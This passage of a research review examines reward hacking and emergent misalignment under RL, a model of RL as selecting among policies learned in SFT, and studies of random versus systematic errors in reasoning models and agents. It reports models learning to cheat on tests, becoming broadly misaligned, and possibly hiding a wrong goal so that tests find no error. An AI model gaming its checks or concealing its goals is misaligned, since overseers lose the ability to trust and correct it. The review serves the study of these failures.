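The RL training may have been too short or poorly tuned. This is plausible for Kimi K2.5, which was harder to train, but less so for GPT-OSS-120b, which learned to cheat reliably. Near the end of its training, GPT-OSS-120b began to write random tokens in a small share of its answers, and the researchers discarded that part of the run. Whatever caused the random tokens could also have affected earlier versions of the model.

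RL may need a preparatory step to produce broad misalignment. Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character, and RL might then strengthen that association. This would explain why the Olmo 7B runs trained on such documents were so misaligned. But Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both saw some misalignment even when they described the hacks only in prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment from later RL. If documents created the association, one might expect these documents to weaken it.

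The tests may also have missed some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues showed that misalignment can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data, so general questions might not reveal it in a model trained on coding tasks. On the other hand, published results may overstate how often reward hacking produces emergent misalignment, because several earlier attempts reportedly failed and went unpublished.

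RL can also change behaviour broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented a model's normal training at OpenAI with a small amount of RL for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. Training the traits only in health conversations also improved behaviour elsewhere.

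What the reward measures may therefore matter more than the use of RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct and Wang and colleagues rewarded bad answers, so both rewards depended on whether the behaviour was good or bad. A reward for passing automatic checks is the same whether a helpful or a malicious character cheated to pass them.

### RL as a choice among existing policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a simple system in which SFT creates several ways of behaving and RL selects one. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be policies that each give a probability to answer y for prompt x. The model follows policy i with weight wᵢ, so its overall behaviour is

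π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Suppose that RL can change only the weights. Each weight depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ). Let rᵢ be policy i's average reward on the training tasks and R̄ the average for the whole mixture. Following the gradient of the reward changes each ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄)

Policies that earn more than the average therefore gain weight at first. Barzdukas and colleagues proved two results for this process, provided that the policies do not all earn the same reward:

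- The weight of every policy that earns less than the best one falls towards zero.
- If two policies tie for the best reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

The result about ties follows from the equation. The logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ equals ηᵢ − ηⱼ. If both policies earn the best reward r*, this difference changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄), which is positive as long as policy i has more weight and the mixture's average reward R̄ is below r*.

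The process does not depend on what the policies do outside the training tasks. To show the consequence, the researchers used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, two policies called Alice and Bob. The model answered multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the policy's name, and after SFT the model used the two names about equally often.

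RL on questions labelled A then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on questions labelled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. This was not an ordinary capability failure, because the model still had the knowledge it needed, but refusing to answer is hardly skilful pursuit of another goal either.

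In a variation closer to goal misgeneralization, each policy answered the other label's questions with the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires working out the correct answer first. RL on one label again worsened performance on the other.

The method also worked with 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. RL on three of the labels selected the one policy that answered questions under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to 0% on the others.

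In a further experiment, each question was labelled with a year, and each policy refused questions from after a certain year. SFT made the model mostly follow the policy with a 2024 cutoff. RL on 2025 questions moved it mainly to the policy with a 2025 cutoff, and RL on 2026 questions moved it to the one with a 2026 cutoff, but it still refused every question labelled 2027. Regular retraining on recent tasks would therefore have fixed each failure only after it appeared.

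These demonstrations are artificial. The models were mostly small, the labels were explicit, and each policy was deliberately trained with SFT to fail under certain labels. The demonstrations show that RL can produce such failures by selecting among behaviours learned through imitation, but not that it often does.

The result about ties also suggests why RL on reward hacking might leave a model's character mostly unchanged. Suppose a model is 19 times as likely to act as a helpful character that cheats on tests as it is to act as a malicious character that cheats. Both earn full reward, and honest policies earn less. RL would then remove the honest policies and increase the helpful character's lead over the malicious one. SFT on insecure code would instead favour the malicious character, because a helpful one would rarely write that code.

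This is a conjecture, since real training changes the policies themselves as well as their weights. It fits Wang and colleagues' finding that RL depends more than SFT on the starting model. Researchers could test it by using SFT to create several versions of a model, each making the malicious character more common by a different amount, then giving every version the same RL on hackable tasks. If the conjecture is right, broad misalignment should grow during RL only in versions where the malicious character started out more common than the helpful one that cheats.

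## Random and systematic errors in frontier reasoning models

Reasoning models make random errors, which often disappear when the same model tries again, and systematic errors, which recur. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the mix in several frontier models and found that errors became less repeatable as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers take this as a sign that future AI systems will fail more through accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results can't show whether imitation or RL causes either kind of error, because the models had both kinds of training. The researchers also used standard benchmarks rather than tasks chosen to differ from the training data.

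### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues run a model many times on the same question and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Over a set of questions i, it is

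Σᵢ varianceᵢ / Σᵢ errorᵢ

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Here the model stays the same, and the randomness comes from sampling its answers and, in some tests, from changing the examples in the prompt.

The calculation is easiest to follow with squared error. For a question with four options, of which A is correct, each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

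| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

For the guesser, the average answer is 0.25 for every option, so bias² is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each guess is as far from that average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also 0.75. The most accurate model in the table has the highest error-incoherence. A value near 1 therefore means that the model's average answer is nearly right and most of the remaining error is scatter, not that the model guesses blindly.

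For multiple-choice questions, the main results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error. With this measure, uniform guessing among four options scores about 0.93 if each answer is a single letter. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both measures.

### Models and tasks

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers or runs for each question or task.

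- MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are both multiple-choice tests. The researchers used ten different sets of examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each. In the main results, the frontier models gave a probability for every option, so they could express uncertainty.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems. An agent edits the code, and the error depends on which automatic tests the new code fails.
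- Model-Written Evals asks about safety, for example whether a model would accept being disconnected. The researchers compared the answers with those labelled as aligned.

On SWE-bench, if the agent's code passes a test in a share p of runs, bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is therefore p, the test's pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a test which failed in one run would pass in another.

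### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

For each task, the researchers sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning or, for SWE-bench, by the number of actions, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length. On GPQA, it rose almost identically in Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger models were more accurate.

Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but about the same accuracy.

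This comparison rules out differences between questions, but a model may still become unsure in some runs, and that uncertainty may lead to both longer reasoning and a less predictable answer. A long argument may also be able to support more of the options than a short one.

The reasoning budget controls how much a model may reason, so changing it is closer to an experiment on the effect of reasoning length. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to correct mistakes. Their evidence therefore supports treating long reasoning as a warning sign of random errors, but not the claim that longer reasoning causes them.

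Averaging several answers also lowers error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance are both 0.2, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent whose actions are irreversible can't use this method, because it gets only one attempt.

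### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, their errors became more repeatable on easy questions and less repeatable on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly, so its share of the error rose. That share also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

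In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the paper emphasizes the exceptions. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in Gemma 3 on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. One of the researchers replied that there was a clear rise in both an experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimizer and a survey. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent, but the rankings reflect people's impressions rather than the entities' errors.

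A more serious objection is that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each answer is a single letter, the main measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. In the following example, two models answer two questions ten times each, and the smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to question 1.

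| Model | Question 1 correct | Question 2 correct | Departures from usual answer | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 | 14 | About 0.29 |
| Larger | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 | 2 | About 1 |

The larger model changes its answer half as often, yet its score is more than three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, both on GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU. Larger models therefore gave more repeatable answers overall, even where a greater share of their few remaining errors was random.

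This objection is weaker against the finding about length. Accuracy was lower on questions that needed longer reasoning. Lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose.

Wrong answers in the benchmarks' answer keys could also affect the results. The calculation assumes that every listed answer is correct, so if one is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears to make a systematic error. This could partly explain why large models' remaining errors on easy questions looked so repeatable.

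### Imitating an optimizer

One experiment used a single training method, imitation. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to copy an optimizer, a program that repeatedly adjusts some numbers to make a function as small as possible. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a list of four numbers and b is the point where the function is lowest. The matrix A determines how steeply the function rises around b. It curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder. The experiment worked as follows:

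1. Start the optimizer from 20,000 random points and let it take 4,096 downhill steps of fixed length from each.
2. Train transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, digit by digit.
3. Start each trained model from 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps, adding each predicted step to its position before it predicts the next one.
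4. Measure the bias and variance of the final positions relative to b.

This is behaviour cloning. In step 3 the clone must deal with the results of its own mistakes, like the drifting car. Larger models followed the optimizer's path for longer. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

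The result fits the claim that imitators fail by breaking down, but the task gave them little chance to fail any other way. The optimizer always headed for the lowest point and, unlike in CoinRun, no competing goal fitted the training data equally well. RobertM also points out that a small model can have high bias because it lacks ability. If it stalls far from the lowest point, its average position is wrong even though it isn't pursuing a different goal.

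"Variance" also has a different meaning here. The models always chose the most probable digit, so a model started twice from the same point would take the same path and make the same errors. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points.

### Repeatable errors and wrong goals

Error-incoherence does not depend on how large or frequent the errors are. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but this is little evidence of whether it could pursue a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that they had deliberately separated the type of error from its frequency. He considers random errors less worrying than systematic ones because, when errors are random, any unintended goal would not persist from one run to the next.

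That reply assumes that pursuing a wrong goal produces repeatable errors. It often does, but a model can also repeat an error that serves no goal. And a model that is pursuing a goal may vary its behavior, as a good poker player varies their bets to be unpredictable while always playing to win.

A model that hides a wrong goal is harder still to detect this way. RobertM argues that the paper assumes such models don't exist, while the researcher replied that their failures would count as bias. That is true once a model acts on its goal, but if it gives the intended answer in every test, there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

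Kinne (2026) adds in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model's answers can stay consistent while gradually moving away from the facts, for example after a series of updates. She gives no measurements of this in language models, and she founded a company that has a method for detecting it.

Error-incoherence also groups together random errors with different causes. A coding agent might lose track of an early instruction, fail to look something up, or resolve two conflicting instructions differently each time. Researchers could test whether the agent has lost track of an instruction by repeating it just before the point where the agent usually goes wrong.

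Evidence from reasoning models supports this objection. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) examined 23 combinations of models and tests. In 14 of them, the model's uncertainty predicted failure best before the reasoning had ended, which suggests that the model committed early to a wrong approach. In the other nine, the prediction kept improving until the end. Reasoning length did not differ systematically between the two patterns. However, the evidence for early commitment was statistically weak in most of the 14 cases.

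Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said they had studied only how consistent errors are across samples. In its ICLR 2026 abstract, *The Hot Mess of AI* describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract limits this claim to their failures.

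In their original blog post, Hägele and colleagues called their results "evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. In the revised post, they call the results "a piece of evidence", use the term "error incoherence" and acknowledge that their method needs well-defined correct answers. But in the revised paper they still conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that do not correspond to any stable goal. The measurements do not support this conclusion, because the researchers measured whether errors recurred and did not test for goals.

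### Repeated errors in newer models

Answers can vary for harmless reasons. Hägele and colleagues show Sonnet 4 switching in almost every run between two answers about being disconnected. A model might do this because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the answers.

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both reasons. They wrote 175 short questions that either had clear answers or involved high stakes, such as whether someone should drive after four beers. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Each model kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Most of the models answered without extended reasoning, so these results do not contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with less repeatable errors.

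Narrow SFT made the answers far less consistent. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code took the equivalent of about 2.4 equally common positions per question, compared with an average of 1.06 for the 16 ordinary models. Asked 20 times who it was, one copy gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Its score on school maths problems fell from 94% to 78%, so a loss of ability may explain part of the inconsistency, but some other fine-tuned copies contradicted themselves without getting worse at maths. Training on politically slanted economics answers also reduced consistency, but mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored it. The experiment tested only narrow imitation training, with no RL version for comparison.

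Many errors in other recent experiments were systematic. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Chance cannot explain this, because there are so many possible sequences.

Even rare errors on easy problems can follow a pattern. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a maths model that repeatedly made an unnecessary unit conversion when a problem mentioned exactly one cup of water. Another model repeatedly failed at a simple multiplication when the fraction in the problem was 2/7. These errors look random to someone who tests each problem once with different numbers.

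*MortarBench* (2026), which has two sets of documents for each question, reports that errors on mortgage applications also recur. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to err on one version of a question when it had erred on the other as when it had answered the other correctly. For other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs, but differences in difficulty between questions could produce similar ratios. If a model had a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 2% chance on the rest, with every attempt independent, its chance of error on the second version would be about 37% after an error on the first and 4.6% after a correct answer. The ratio would be about 8 without any false beliefs.

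### Repeated runs of long tasks

A single success rate does not show whether an agent's failures are random. An agent that succeeds half the time might complete the same half of the tasks on every run, or complete each task on half of its runs. With the pass-or-fail calculation used for SWE-bench, error-incoherence would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes this criticism of studies that measure the length of task an agent can complete half the time.

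The same paper cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If all tasks had been equally difficult and failures independent, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times (0.61⁸). Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks.

Recent agents show a similar mixture. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded only sometimes on about 42% of tasks and never on about 22%.

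In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of 50 tasks, depending on the model. The study also ran a version of Anthropic's Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 12 tasks every time, 12 sometimes and 63 never. Those 63 tasks account for about 90% of its failed runs, so most of its failures were repeatable, at least in their outcome.

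Very long runs can also go wrong suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's context window was, so a lack of room for earlier text does not seem to explain them.

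An agent that fails every time may still make a different mistake on each attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separately measures how consistently an agent succeeds and how consistent its actions are. Measuring the consistency of actions would still not identify a wrong goal, because an agent can pursue the same goal through different actions.
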